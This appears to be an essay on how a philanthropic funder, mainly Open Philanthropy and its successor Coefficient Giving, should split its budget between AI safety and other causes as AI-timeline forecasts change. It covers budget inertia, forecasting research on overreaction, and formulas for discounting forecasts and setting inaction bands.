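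Specialist staff make cuts harder too. Someone who has spent eight years learning which vaccine groups are any good can't move to AI interpretability next month, and if they leave, the funder loses their contacts and judgement. The funder also has to ask these staff how much good their programme does, so each bucket has people inside the organisation who have an interest in defending it and know more about it than the trustees. This is an inference from how such organisations work, not a documented cause of delay. Berger's annual letters don't describe teams fighting to keep their budgets, though the March 2026 letter does mention that some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews remain.

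Some public promises are more binding than others. Berger (2023), in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, reported that Open Philanthropy had tentatively planned to give 500 million dollars to charities recommended by GiveWell in 2022, but gave 350 million after the stock market fell. It also dropped its published goal of tripling its 2021 giving by 2025. By contrast, Coefficient Giving made a firm commitment in October 2023 to give 300 million dollars to GiveWell's recommendations over three years, then renewed the funding early at a higher rate, according to its *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025). Such a commitment sets a minimum, which the funder can exceed at any time without breaking its promise.

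Money from other donors can be even harder to move. In 2024, about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed came from donors other than its main funder, Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Berger wrote that treating these dollars as interchangeable would do the donors a disservice. One pooled fund had raised $104 million to spend on lead poisoning over four years. The organisation would not be entitled to spend that money on AI safety, however alarming AI forecasts became.

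A funder can make some exits easier by planning them at the start. Open Philanthropy funded the purchase of Wytham Abbey, an event venue near Oxford, after agreeing with the owner that it would ask for a sale if the venue was not cost-effective enough. It later asked for the sale. In a different kind of exit, it left criminal justice reform by turning the programme into an independent organisation in late 2021. Nearly four years earlier, Karnofsky had recommended keeping the programme's budget steady for at least several more years.

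Cuts and growth happen at different speeds, so their order matters. If the funder immediately cuts the long-timeline bucket to 50 million dollars but the two AI safety grantmakers can still spend only 20 million, 30 million goes unspent. Under the earlier formula with a target of 50%, that year is as bad as losing 37% of the budget, compared with 20% if the funder had left the split alone. The true loss is smaller because the unspent money keeps some value for later years. Still, the funder does better by cutting one programme only as fast as the other can use the money, or by funding one-off projects in the meantime.

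### Open Philanthropy's policy and its practice

Much of Open Philanthropy's inertia was deliberate. It wrote in its January 2018 plan, under the heading "Smoothing and inertia", that it generally expected to stay in a cause long enough to have an effect, judge the work fairly and honour implicit commitments to grantees. It also expected to avoid changing allocations often and to spread large budget changes, especially cuts, over several years.

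Karnofsky gave practical reasons for stable budgets. Specialists can plan better with them, and the organisation doesn't have to compare every grant with its options in every other cause. That comparison is close to impossible when one person knows the grant and someone else knows the alternatives.

The same plan expected a cluster of long-termist buckets to receive at least half of all available capital. Through 2022, about 70% of Open Philanthropy's funding went to global health and wellbeing, a portfolio that includes farm animal welfare and scientific research, and 30% went to longtermist areas. The plan's figure is a share of capital, some of which the funder might not spend for decades, while the 70/30 split is a share of the grants made so far. A funder could reserve half its capital for long-term causes and still have given them only 30% of its grants if it had found fewer grants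 worth making there. Berger gave roughly this explanation, saying that the size and number of good opportunities had been the main limit on longtermist spending. The 70/30 split therefore resulted mostly from limited capacity, and nobody seems to have defended it as the right proportion.

The smoothing policy didn't prevent large swings either. Open Philanthropy gave GiveWell's recommendations $300 million in 2021, $350 million in 2022 and $87 million in 2024. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced an increase in that year's allocation from $175 million to $1 billion. These changes are as large as the ones Tadepalli feared would cripple animal charities.

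GiveWell could tolerate changes in Open Philanthropy's funding better than most. It has many other donors, and Open Philanthropy's 87 million dollars made up about a fifth of the 397 million GiveWell directed in 2024. Open Philanthropy also had no large in-house team whose work depended on that budget line. Lock-in was weakest where money passed through a large intermediary and much stronger in the programmes that specialists ran themselves, including AI safety.

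### The review of 2022 to 2024

In autumn 2022, Open Philanthropy decided to reconsider how it divided money between its two portfolios. It expected to have an updated "house view" by the end of 2023, along with a plan for reviewing it over time. Staff would make a recommendation, and Tuna and Moskovitz would make the final decision.

Berger published the result in March 2024. The organisation would aim to roughly double its spending on global catastrophic risks (its new name for the longtermist portfolio) over the next few years. It would keep the higher standard for these grants that it had adopted after FTX collapsed, so the increase depended on finding enough projects that met it. Berger estimated that the pool of such projects had been growing by about 50% a year, fast enough to double in under two years, though he saw early signs of a slowdown. GiveWell's recommendations would get $100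 million a year, and budgets for other health and animal programmes would stay the same or grow.

He listed three developments behind the change: a fall in assets, the end of the FTX Future Fund and the progress of AI.

Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half during 2022 and later regained half of the loss. Under the logarithmic formula, this should not have changed the shares, since the target doesn't depend on the size of the budget. Berger assumed a different pattern of returns, under which a poorer funder should cut more from global health. He thought most global health opportunities were close to the minimum standard for funding, so raising it slightly would rule out many of them. Opportunities in catastrophic risk varied much more, and the best would meet almost any standard.

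Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund gave money to catastrophic-risk work. Open Philanthropy had predicted, "very wrongly, in hindsight", that the fund would eventually grant tens of billions of dollars. Its collapse cut expected future funding for the field by more than half. If returns are logarithmic, this more than doubles what the next dollar achieves. In the share formula, doubling the value of each dollar in one bucket doubles the ratio of its share to the other's, so a 30/70 split becomes 46/54. Doubling the smaller budget and leaving the larger one unchanged gives the same split. The calculation is rough and assumes 30/70 was right to begin with, but it suggests that the loss of the Future Fund could have justified the whole decision without any change in AI forecasts.

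Berger called the effect of AI more complicated. Public interest had made AI risk less neglected as a subject of discussion, though other philanthropists still gave little. New laws, summits and government safety institutes had made policy work look more tractable. On importance, he said the rapid advances had led him to expect "more transformative outcomes", while some colleagues were less surprised because they had already thought such breakthroughs likely. His judgement is partly about how much AI will change the world, which is a separate question from when. The letter described a vast social impact "over the next few decades", which is unlikely wording for someone whose ten-year probability had just jumped to 50%.

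In May 2023, Berger said the review had begun because the longtermist programmes had matured enough to absorb more money and the fall in assets had made trade-offs more direct. He didn't mention AI progress, although ChatGPT and GPT-4 were already out. Open Philanthropy never published weights for its three reasons, so outsiders can't tell exactly how much each contributed. On this evidence, shorter timelines were a supporting reason for the 2024 decision, but probably not the largest.

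### What the delay cost

Between 2019 and 2022, Open Philanthropy's catastrophic-risk grants grew more than sevenfold while its programme staff doubled, so each person handled at least three and a half times as much money. Berger concluded that the organisation had hired too slowly and lacked the staff to take the opportunities that appeared when AI became a public issue. It had also paused new commitments in the portfolio, and lifted the pause only in early 2023. That year it expanded mostly by hiring, and catastrophic-risk grants hardly rose.

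The review also delayed work that had nothing to do with AI. Open Philanthropy had considered lead poisoning a possible cause to fund since 2019 and had commissioned a report that appeared in 2021. In March 2023 it was about to start looking for someone to run a programme on lead and other public health regulation, but it postponed the search because nobody knew what budget global health would have after the review. A dedicated budget for lead came six months later. Berger thought each postponement had seemed reasonable by itself, but that together they made a "painfully long delay". He thought he should have accepted the risk of having to cut back later.

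Spending on technical AI safety research took longest to respond. The team committed roughly $50 million in 2024, the year the organisation announced its plan to double catastrophic-risk spending. In March 2025 Berger judged this rate "too slow". The organisation had failed to find a senior outside hire, had been disappointed by its past spending on technical research, and had not updated fast enough on how AI progress was changing the returns. Only the last of these is a failure to respond to evidence, and that evidence concerned how productive the research had become, not when transformative AI would arrive.

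Spending on this programme rose sharply in 2025, about two and a half years after the review began. If the funder in the example had a target of 50% throughout and took that long to move from 20/80, it would lose the equivalent of half a year's budget before the first extra grant went out. Open Philanthropy's own loss is harder to estimate. Berger noted in 2025 that it remained to be seen how the faster spending would turn out, and if the new grants prove weak, the loss from the slow years will look smaller.

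### More money for everything

The technical safety team published a detailed call for proposals in early 2025, with a simplified approval process. Another team began preparing for the possibility that transformative AI is only a few years away. Berger admitted in the March 2026 letter that people with short timelines had predicted AI progress much better than he had. He had started each of the past few years half expecting a slowdown.

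The table gives the published figures for the largest categories. The categories overlap, and some figures count commitments while others may count payments, so adding them up wouldn't give a reliable total.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | $46 million | $157 million | – |
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | – | – |
| AI safety and catastrophic biorisk together | – | – | about $1 billion |
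| Biosecurity | – | – | over $100 million |
| GiveWell's recommendations | $87 million | – | $1 billion |
| All giving | – | over $1 billion | about $2 billion |

The 168 million dollars in the second row comes from Coefficient Giving's September 2026 update. The 1 billion below it, from the organisation's recruitment notice, also covers biosecurity and AI policy, so comparing the two would overstate how fast the AI work has grown. In March 2026 the organisation warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because some teams would spend their time creating new organisations. Large grants to established groups take less staff time per dollar. One example is the 36 million dollars for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in November 2025 (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

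The $2 billion total comes from Smith's article, and The Next Web attributes about half of it to the GiveWell allocation. AI safety and biorisk would take up the other half, leaving nothing for farm animals, scientific research and everything else, so the total is either out of date or counted differently. Catastrophic risks would have about 50% of the money if the remaining programmes received nothing, and about 40% if they received $500 million on top of the $2 billion. Both shares are well above the historical 30%, and the higher one matches the half that Karnofsky expected in 2018.

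Timelines played a larger part in this increase than in the 2024 decision. The recruitment notice of May 2026 said that timelines appeared to be shortening and that there were quite plausibly only a few years left to prepare. But shorter timelines are also a reason to speed up global health giving, so they give little guidance on how to split money between the two buckets. Coefficient Giving argues that if people manage transformative AI safely, it could make the world so much richer that poor countries would need less aid, so a fixed pot of health money should go out sooner. The organisation called this a secondary factor, behind its expectation of large future donations, and said that Berger and Otis Reid, who runs the health portfolio, have different timelines.

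The health side could also take money much faster. Coefficient Giving added 825 million dollars to the GiveWell allocation with one decision. Its own AI teams would need more than 80 additional people to place the same sum, at 10 million dollars per grantmaker. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell jointly funded a single grant of 276 million dollars for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which is more than Coefficient Giving committed to technical AI safety, security and field-building in all of 2024. Even GiveWell will have trouble placing a billion dollars, which is two and a half times what it directed in 2024.

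*Eric Dalva's quick takes* criticised the GiveWell decision, arguing that donations elsewhere would have higher expected returns over ten years under a wide range of beliefs about AI, biosecurity and other issues. If a shortage of grantmakers is what limits AI grants, the health money takes little from AI safety this year. But it could leave less for later years, when there will be more grantmakers and the money would otherwise still be available.

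Berger said in 2024 that Open Philanthropy expected to revisit the allocation before the end of 2026. By late October 2026, Coefficient Giving had announced new funds, new managers and larger budgets on its blog, but no new split between the two portfolios. Dalva's post quotes Moskovitz as saying budgets were "surging" in every category. When budgets grow that much, a funder can change its shares without cutting anyone's funding. If its total budget rose to 160 million dollars, the funder in the example could reach 50/50 and leave the long-timeline bucket at 80 million.

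This option lasts only as long as the growth. Coefficient Giving describes the health increase as a one-off surge and says the future donations depend on extremely volatile assets. The Next Web points out that a fall in AI share prices would shrink the budget for checking AI just when the need for checking became clearer. But a crash might also reflect slower progress, which would make a smaller AI budget less of a problem. In either case, Coefficient Giving would again have to decide whom to cut, and by then many more people would depend on its grants.

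### Organisations that moved faster

80,000 Hours, the careers charity, changed direction much faster. In March 2025 it announced that it would put its new effort into helping people work on a safe transition to AGI, because it thought companies might build AGI by 2030. It kept its older advice on other problems online. The charity's main resources are its staff's time and its audience's attention. It could redirect both more easily because no outside groups depended on it to pay their staff, as laboratories depend on grants. Causes that had relied on it for recruits did lose some support.

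Open Philanthropy was one of 80,000 Hours' funders, and Berger lists marketing and general support for the organization among the 2022 grants. When a grantee with unrestricted money shifts its priorities toward AI, the funder supports more AI work even though the funder's budget shares have not changed. A funder that measures its exposure to short timelines by the totals in its budget categories will miss these shifts.

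The Future Fund expanded quickly with outside money. It launched in February 2022 and had committed more than 100 million dollars by that summer, partly by giving outside experts their own budgets to distribute. This got around the shortage of grantmakers that held Open Philanthropy back. Then FTX failed in November. Some grantees had already made decisions based on promised money that never came, and others faced demands to return what they had received. Open Philanthropy helped some of them.

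The fund failed because of fraud at the company behind it, so its collapse isn't evidence that fast grantmaking picks bad projects. But it does show how much a sudden stop damages organisations that have just grown. The fund's apparent wealth also affected other donors' judgement. Open Philanthropy agreed to fund Wytham Abbey when FTX's commitments made money look plentiful, and Berger said the grant would not have met the standard adopted after the collapse. He didn't consider that alone a serious error, because if all of a funder's grants still look good after its expected funding halves, it was probably spending too cautiously before. But he regretted overlooking the harm to the reputations of people who weren't involved in the purchase.

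## Testing whether a fixed share protects against hype

A funder that changes its shares slowly at least avoids reacting to excitement that fades within a year. Suppose a striking new model pushes the forecast from 20% to 50%, and twelve months later the forecast is back at 20%. A funder that followed the forecast would have hired three grantmakers and taken 30 million dollars a year from its long-timeline programmes, and would now have to reverse both changes. A funder that kept its 20/80 split would have nothing to reverse. If forecasts usually rise and fall back like this when an impressive model appears, a funder with a fixed share gains protection against hype and gives up little.

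For a fixed share to protect against hype, forecasts must overshoot, meaning that they move further than the evidence warrants at the time. A forecast can rise on good evidence, fall on later evidence, and be reasonable at both points. The overshoot must also be large. With logarithmic returns and equal stakes, staying at 20% does as well as jumping to 50% when the right share p satisfies p ln 2.5 = (1 − p) ln 1.6, which gives about 34%. Given only those two options, the funder should stay at 20% only if more than half of the reported rise was a mistake. Finally, 20% must have been roughly right before the news arrived.

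### A test for forecasts that move too much

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) gives a way to check whether someone's probabilities move too much, even if we don't know what evidence that person saw. If p is the probability the person assigns to an event, their uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 50% and zero when they are certain. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. For someone who updates by Bayes' rule, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If that person will eventually learn whether the event happens, the total expected movement is therefore the starting value of p(1 − p).

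The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single step from p to q,

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

A Bayesian can't expect their credence to rise or fall, so the average value of q is p and the right-hand side averages zero. The same is true of every later step.

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, one after the other. The chance that both land heads starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to zero and stays there, so the movement is 1/16. If the first coin lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either zero or 100%, so the movement is 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16.

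The forecast that went from 20% to 50% and back has a movement of 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. Its uncertainty is 0.16 at both ends, so all of the movement is excess. Excess movement in one series does little to prove overreaction. In the coin example, someone who reasons perfectly moves 5/16 half the time, when the expected figure is 3/16. Augenblick and Rabin's general bound implies that a Bayesian who starts at 20% will have a total movement above 2.18 at most 5% of the time. A credence would need 25 jumps between 20% and 50% to exceed 2.18. The bound is conservative, but even a much tighter one would not show that a single rise and fall was an overreaction.

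A single series of small changes can't prove underreaction either. If an event could happen on any day and keeps not happening, a sensible forecaster may lower its probability in tiny steps for years.

The test is more useful with many series. Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb is to have a total movement of at least 3, which would take about 19 resolved questions that each started at 20%. A funder can't get that many from its own credence in short timelines, but it could from the short-range AI questions its forecasters answer, and it could then learn which forecasters tend to overreact.

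A funder has to run the test on the fixed-deadline probabilities it records at each review, not on median dates. Suppose a forecaster gives general AI a 49% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 51% chance by 2055, with the two-point difference spread evenly over the years between. The median is 2045. Shifting those two points to before 2035 moves the median ten years earlier, although the probability for 2035 has hardly changed. Another forecaster, more confident about the date, might need far more evidence to move the median by one year. Augenblick and Rabin prove a related result for expected values: any series of them, however erratic, could be very likely for some Bayesian. The squared movement of an expected value can be judged only against the fall in its variance, and their equation doesn't cover medians.

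The working paper, Augenblick and Rabin (2019), applied the test to real forecasts. Between 2011 and 2014, 3,408 volunteers gave almost 600,000 probabilities for 291 geopolitical events. Their beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. The organisers paid them for taking part, not for accuracy, which may have made them careless. Excess movement was also a fairly stable trait. Among people who made more forecasts than average, the correlation between excess movement in the first and second halves of a year was 0.71.

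Prices on Betfair, a betting market, moved about 5% too much during sports matches, and only about 1% too much once Augenblick and Rabin removed the smallest trades. The win probabilities on a baseball website, which an algorithm calculates from past games, moved 7% too little. So individuals overreacted, though not wildly, and a market in which people risked money hardly did. A funder has more reason to discount a sudden change in one forecaster's estimate than in a well-run aggregate.

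### Weak news and strong news

An average excess of 20% can hide errors in both directions. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, propose that people usually know which way news points but are unsure how strong it is, so they treat most news as moderately strong, overreacting to weak news and underreacting to strong news.

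To test this, they showed 500 people a card from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and asked how likely it was that the card came from each deck. People treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were. They began to underreact when the card's suit identified the correct deck more than about 60% of the time, a Bayes factor of 1.5. Earlier experiments of this kind had used only signals at least that strong, which helps explain why they mostly found underreaction. In a second experiment, basketball fans overreacted to baskets scored early in a game, when a basket is only weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets near the end.

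Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern in about 20 years of prices for options on the American stock market. Months before an option expired, beliefs moved back and forth while uncertainty fell very little. In the last two weeks, beliefs moved by the right amount or too little.

If timeline forecasts work like this, a funder is most likely to overreact to ordinary AI news, because most single announcements are weak evidence about whether transformative AI will arrive within ten years. Suppose a year brings ten announcements that each favour short timelines by a Bayes factor of 1.1, even after accounting for the others. Together they should raise a credence from 20% to 39%. Someone who treats each as twice as strong, with a factor of 1.21, ends at 63%. But a funder who weighs a year like 2022 as a whole may underreact, because the factor of 2.25 taken from Lifland's forecasts and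 the factor of 4 needed to reach 50% are both well inside the range where the card players underreacted.

Other research gives more support to the worry about hype. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) reports that surveys of economic and financial forecasts mostly show overreaction, especially at long horizons and for quantities whose changes don't last. The model in *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) predicts overreaction when the environment is complex and the signals are noisy, conditions that describe AI forecasting well.

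How people react to new information also depends on the question they are asked. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2024) gave people the same information and found that they underreacted when they inferred the underlying state but overreacted when they revised a forecast. By analogy, a funder might overreact to a big launch if it asks "when will advanced AI arrive?" and underreact if it asks "which kind of world are we in?" None of these studies used AI timelines, so they show only that overreaction is plausible.

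### The record on AI forecasts

AI forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) describes a contest that his research group at Berkeley ran on Hypermind, which pays people for accurate forecasts. In 2021, contestants predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for the end of June in each of the next four years. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 169 participants, made up of specialists and superforecasters. Of its 172 questions, 38 had known answers when the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The 2025 survey that Epoch AI analysed had 421 respondents, most of them fairly junior people in AI who expected it to advance quickly.

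| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Hypermind, for June 2022** | | |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | somewhat lower |
| **Tournament of 2022** | | |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (specialists) | achieved in July 2025 |
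| **Survey, for the end of 2025** | | |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

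The MATH result was the largest surprise. In a separate forecast for 2026, Samotsvety had given about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3%, the score reached in 2022. The timing exaggerates the miss somewhat, because the record came out on the day the contest question closed. In the tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened on four AI benchmarks, and specialists gave 24.6%. Scores on these benchmarks tend to rise together, so the misses are not independent.

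The 2025 survey looks better. Its median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, but too high on SWE-bench Verified. By then forecasters had several years of fast progress to extrapolate from. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* still describes a later panel's median benchmark forecasts as low, although a quarter of the panel's superforecasters expected at least 60% accuracy on a hard programming test by 2030.

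Forecasters who start far too low can overreact to a new model and still end up below the truth. It is therefore more useful, when judging hype, to look at what forecasters did after a surprise and whether they regretted it. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) gives a small example. After the shock of June 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for a year later. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result at the 66th. Metaculus, which had been slightly more optimistic about progress, did slightly better.

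Forecasters who expected less progress did worse. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt thought combining two existing techniques would give 74.2%. The true score was far outside Hypermind's range. In the first stage of the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put only a 5% chance on MATH scores above 55% by 2024, because they had not allowed for the model that had just raised the record to 50%. In this case, the people who changed their forecasts most after a striking result were closest to the truth. Steinhardt was scoring his own forecasts, and he stresses that he made only two.

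One result from the tournament favours keeping the share fixed. Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, in areas such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy, where no change is usually a good guess. In August 2021, the same rule would have predicted a MATH score of 6.9% for the following June. The median of all participants' forecasts showed weak signs of beating the no-change rule, but not of beating a rule that extended the current trend.

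### Forecasts that came too early

Forecasts of AI's effects on the world have often been too early. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In April 2019, Elon Musk said Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but the company didn't open its first small service until 2025. These examples show that forecasts can be many years too early, but not how often this happens, because people remember such predictions for failing and Musk was selling cars.

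More recent evidence is mixed. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected public concern about technology to rise much more than it did, and some with the highest forecasts expected AI to disrupt the job market. But respondents also predicted only about half the revenue that AI companies earned. Metaculus's median forecast date for weakly general AI, January 2026, passed without the question resolving. This is only weak evidence of hype, because a median date should pass without the event about half the time.

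This evidence doesn't settle when transformative AI will arrive. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. It thinks its survey largely supports him, with revenue as a possible exception. In that survey, people who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 were no better at forecasting benchmarks than people who expected a later date. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on its resolved questions and their beliefs about long-run risks. It also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, a question that remains open. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. The superforecasters' mistakes on MATH are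 a reason to take their 1% less seriously, but it could still prove more accurate.

### How much of a change to believe

A funder that suspects some hype in a forecast can move part of the way. Write the reported change as S + N, where S is the change the evidence warrants and N is noise that is zero on average and unrelated to S. Noise includes overexcitement, changes in who responds and careless answers. If the funder moves by a fraction k of the reported change, its expected squared error is

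(1 − k)² · var(S) + k² · var(N)

The first part is the loss from ignoring real news and the second is the loss from acting on noise. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives

k = var(S) / (var(S) + var(N))

Minimizing expected squared error is a reasonable aim for the budget as well, because the loss from a modest gap between the actual and target share grows roughly with the square of the gap. If noise makes up half of the variance in reported changes, then k, the fraction of a reported change to adopt, is one half, and a reported rise from 20% to 50% justifies a credence of 35%. Ignoring reported changes and adopting them in full then have the same expected squared error, and adopting half of each change cuts that error in half.

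The excess-movement test gives a rough estimate of k. Random errors add to the measured movement without reducing uncertainty, so if all excess movement were random error, k would be the fall in uncertainty divided by the movement. For the volunteers who moved 20% too much, that is 1/1.2, or 83%, and a reported 50% would justify 45%. A k of one half would require forecasts to move twice as much as they should. Augenblick and Rabin doubt that random reporting errors could be large enough to explain the volunteers' whole excess, so some of it was probably overreaction, and the right correction for that may differ between pieces of news. Timeline forecasts may also be noisier than forecasts about next year's elections. Nobody can yet measure how much noisier, so any k for them, including one half, is a judgement.

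Waiting also helps to separate news from noise. Suppose half the variance in a single reading is noise, and the forecast is still at 50% a year later. If each year's noise is independent and no other news has arrived, averaging the two readings halves the noise variance, so k rises to two thirds and the credence to 40%. A third reading at 50% would raise the credence to 42.5%. Averaging doesn't remove a lasting error, such as every forecaster misreading the same benchmark, because the later readings contain the same error.

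### Discounting the same forecast twice

The funder can apply this discount to its credence or to its budget, but it shouldn't do both. Suppose its credence and its short-timeline share both start at 20%. Its research staff hear a forecast of 50%, allow for noise and report 35%. The trustees, who have also heard about hype, move the share only halfway to 35%, which brings it to 27.5%. The share has risen by 7.5 points, a quarter of the 30-point gap between 20% and the forecast, though staff and trustees each meant to move by half. A third person applying the same discount would cut the move to an eighth.

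The next table compares the possible shares, assuming the rise was equally likely to be entirely real or entirely noise. It gives the yearly loss as a percentage of the budget, calculated first with the same formula as before and then without the cost of moving the money.

| Short-timeline share | If the rise was noise | If the rise was real | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | 0% | 20% | 10% |
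| 27.5% (discounted twice) | 1.5% | 10.7% | 6.1% |
| 35% (discounted once) | 5.3% | 4.6% | 4.9% |
| 50% (no discount) | 17.5% | 0% | 8.8% |

Discounting twice does fairly little harm here, and is still much better than leaving the budget unchanged. It is also easy to do without noticing, because the first discount may have happened outside the organisation. A forecaster who distrusts their own excitement will already have lowered the number. A funder that works out its own Bayes factor, and so reaches 36% when the headlines suggest 50%, has also already discounted. It is better to discount the credence than the budget change, because staff can record the raw forecast, the discount and the reason, and check all three later. If trustees then want to move more slowly because hiring and cutting are expensive, that is a separate reason and should have its own number.

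### What a fixed share assumes

In this formula, a fixed share sets k at zero, which is right only if reported changes carry no information about when transformative AI will arrive. Someone might believe this because no long-range AI forecast of that kind has yet resolved, but the same reasoning would apply to the original 20%, which was also a forecast, presumably from much the same sources. If later forecasts are worthless, it is hard to see why the first one should permanently set aside a fifth of the budget.

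A fixed share keeps any error in the first split. If the right share was 35% all along, a funder that holds 20% will be 15 percentage points too low every year, whatever evidence arrives. A split made in 2021, when forecasters expected a score of 12.7% on the MATH benchmark, could realistically have this problem. A split first made in spring 2023 could instead be too high. Excitement about GPT-4 was near its peak then, and if it inflated the forecasts the funder used, a fixed share would stay too high long after forecasters had lowered their estimates.

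A fixed share also keeps a funder from responding to any alarm, true or false. Its protection against hype is most useful to a funder that would otherwise react fully to every headline. A funder that can discount a forecast once, and record how it did so, gets most of that protection and can still respond when the news is real.

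## Deciding when to move the shares, and how far

After a funder has discounted a forecast and worked out its target share, the target will usually differ from its current share. A funder that never moves its share is back to a fixed share, but one that moves all the way to the target every time repeatedly pays the costs of hiring and cutting, often to undo last year's change.

### Five rules

The simplest rule is a calendar review, in which the funder sets its shares on a fixed date, say every second January, and leaves them alone in between. This takes very little forecasting and gives staff and grantees a known period of stability. It suits a funder whose credence changes slowly, or one that finds each review expensive. Its weakness is that evidence arriving between reviews doesn't affect the shares until the next one.

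With an inaction band, the funder checks its target regularly but moves the shares only if the gap between them and the target is larger than some threshold. The funder needs a recorded credence and an estimate of how much work and disruption a move would cause. A band suits a funder for which even a small change is disruptive, because trustees have to meet, staff have to rewrite their plans and grantees start to worry.

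Partial adjustment closes a set fraction of the gap between current and target shares at every review. It suits changes that get much harder when made quickly, such as hiring. If a team adds five grantmakers at once instead of one a year, it may have nobody free to train them.

The funder can also agree on triggers in advance, such as "if our credence reaches 40%, the short-timeline share becomes 40%". This approach needs the most foresight, since somebody has to choose the numbers before seeing the evidence. It is useful when trustees doubt that they will act under pressure, or when grantees need to know what would change their funding. Deals between buckets depend on such triggers.

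Full tracking moves the share to the target at every reading. It is best if moving the share is free, as it nearly is for money given through large outside funds with other donors.

### When a gap is worth closing

A threshold for the inaction band follows from the loss formula. With equal stakes and logarithmic returns, a gap g between the actual and target share costs about g²/(2p(1 − p)) of the budget each year, where p is the credence. If the gap would last T years, leaving it open costs T times as much. Let c be the one-off cost of moving, as a fraction of a year's budget. Moving is worthwhile if

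T·g²/(2p(1 − p)) > c

which means that g has to be larger than

√(2p(1 − p)c/T)

Suppose the credence is 25%, a move costs $5 million of the funder's $100 million, and the funder expects the gap to last three years. The threshold is then √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.05/3), or about 8 percentage points. The funder should ignore a rise in its target from 20% to 25% and act on a rise from 20% to 50%. The exact loss formula gives a threshold of 7.3 points if the short-timeline bucket has too little and 8.4 if it has too much, because a shortage of the same size does more harm in the smaller bucket.

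The estimate of T matters as much as the estimate of c. Suppose the target has an even chance of returning to its old value after one year. The gap then lasts two years on average instead of three, and half the time the funder will pay another 5 million to move back. This raises the expected cost to 7.5 million and the threshold to about 12 points.

Even a funder that expects no fall in the target on average has some reason to wait, because the next change is uncertain. If the target falls back, the funder has avoided moving the shares up and then down again. If it rises further, the funder can make one large move instead of two small ones, and so incur any fixed cost of moving only once.

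A rough model can replace the guess at T. Let the target wander up or down with a typical yearly change of σ, and let the funder close the whole gap whenever it reaches h. On average it takes h²/σ² years for the gap to grow that large, so moving costs cσ²/h² a year. Between moves the squared gap averages h²/6, which costs h²/(12p(1 − p)) a year. The sum of the two costs is smallest when

h⁴ = 12p(1 − p)cσ²

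With the same credence and cost, h is about 13 points if the target typically changes by 5 points a year, and about 18 if it typically changes by 10. A more volatile target calls for a wider band, even though each gap it opens between the target and the current shares is real.

Because of the fourth power in this formula, the band's width depends only weakly on the cost of a move. If a move cost a sixteenth as much, about 300,000 dollars, the band would still be half as wide, at 6.5 points. Economists find the same pattern in investing. *Asymptotics for Fixed Transaction Costs* (2013) derives a fourth-root rule for investors who pay a fixed fee per trade, and *Asset prices and trading volume under fixed transactions costs* (Lo, Mamaysky and Wang, 2004) shows that even small fixed costs can lead investors to leave large deviations uncorrected.

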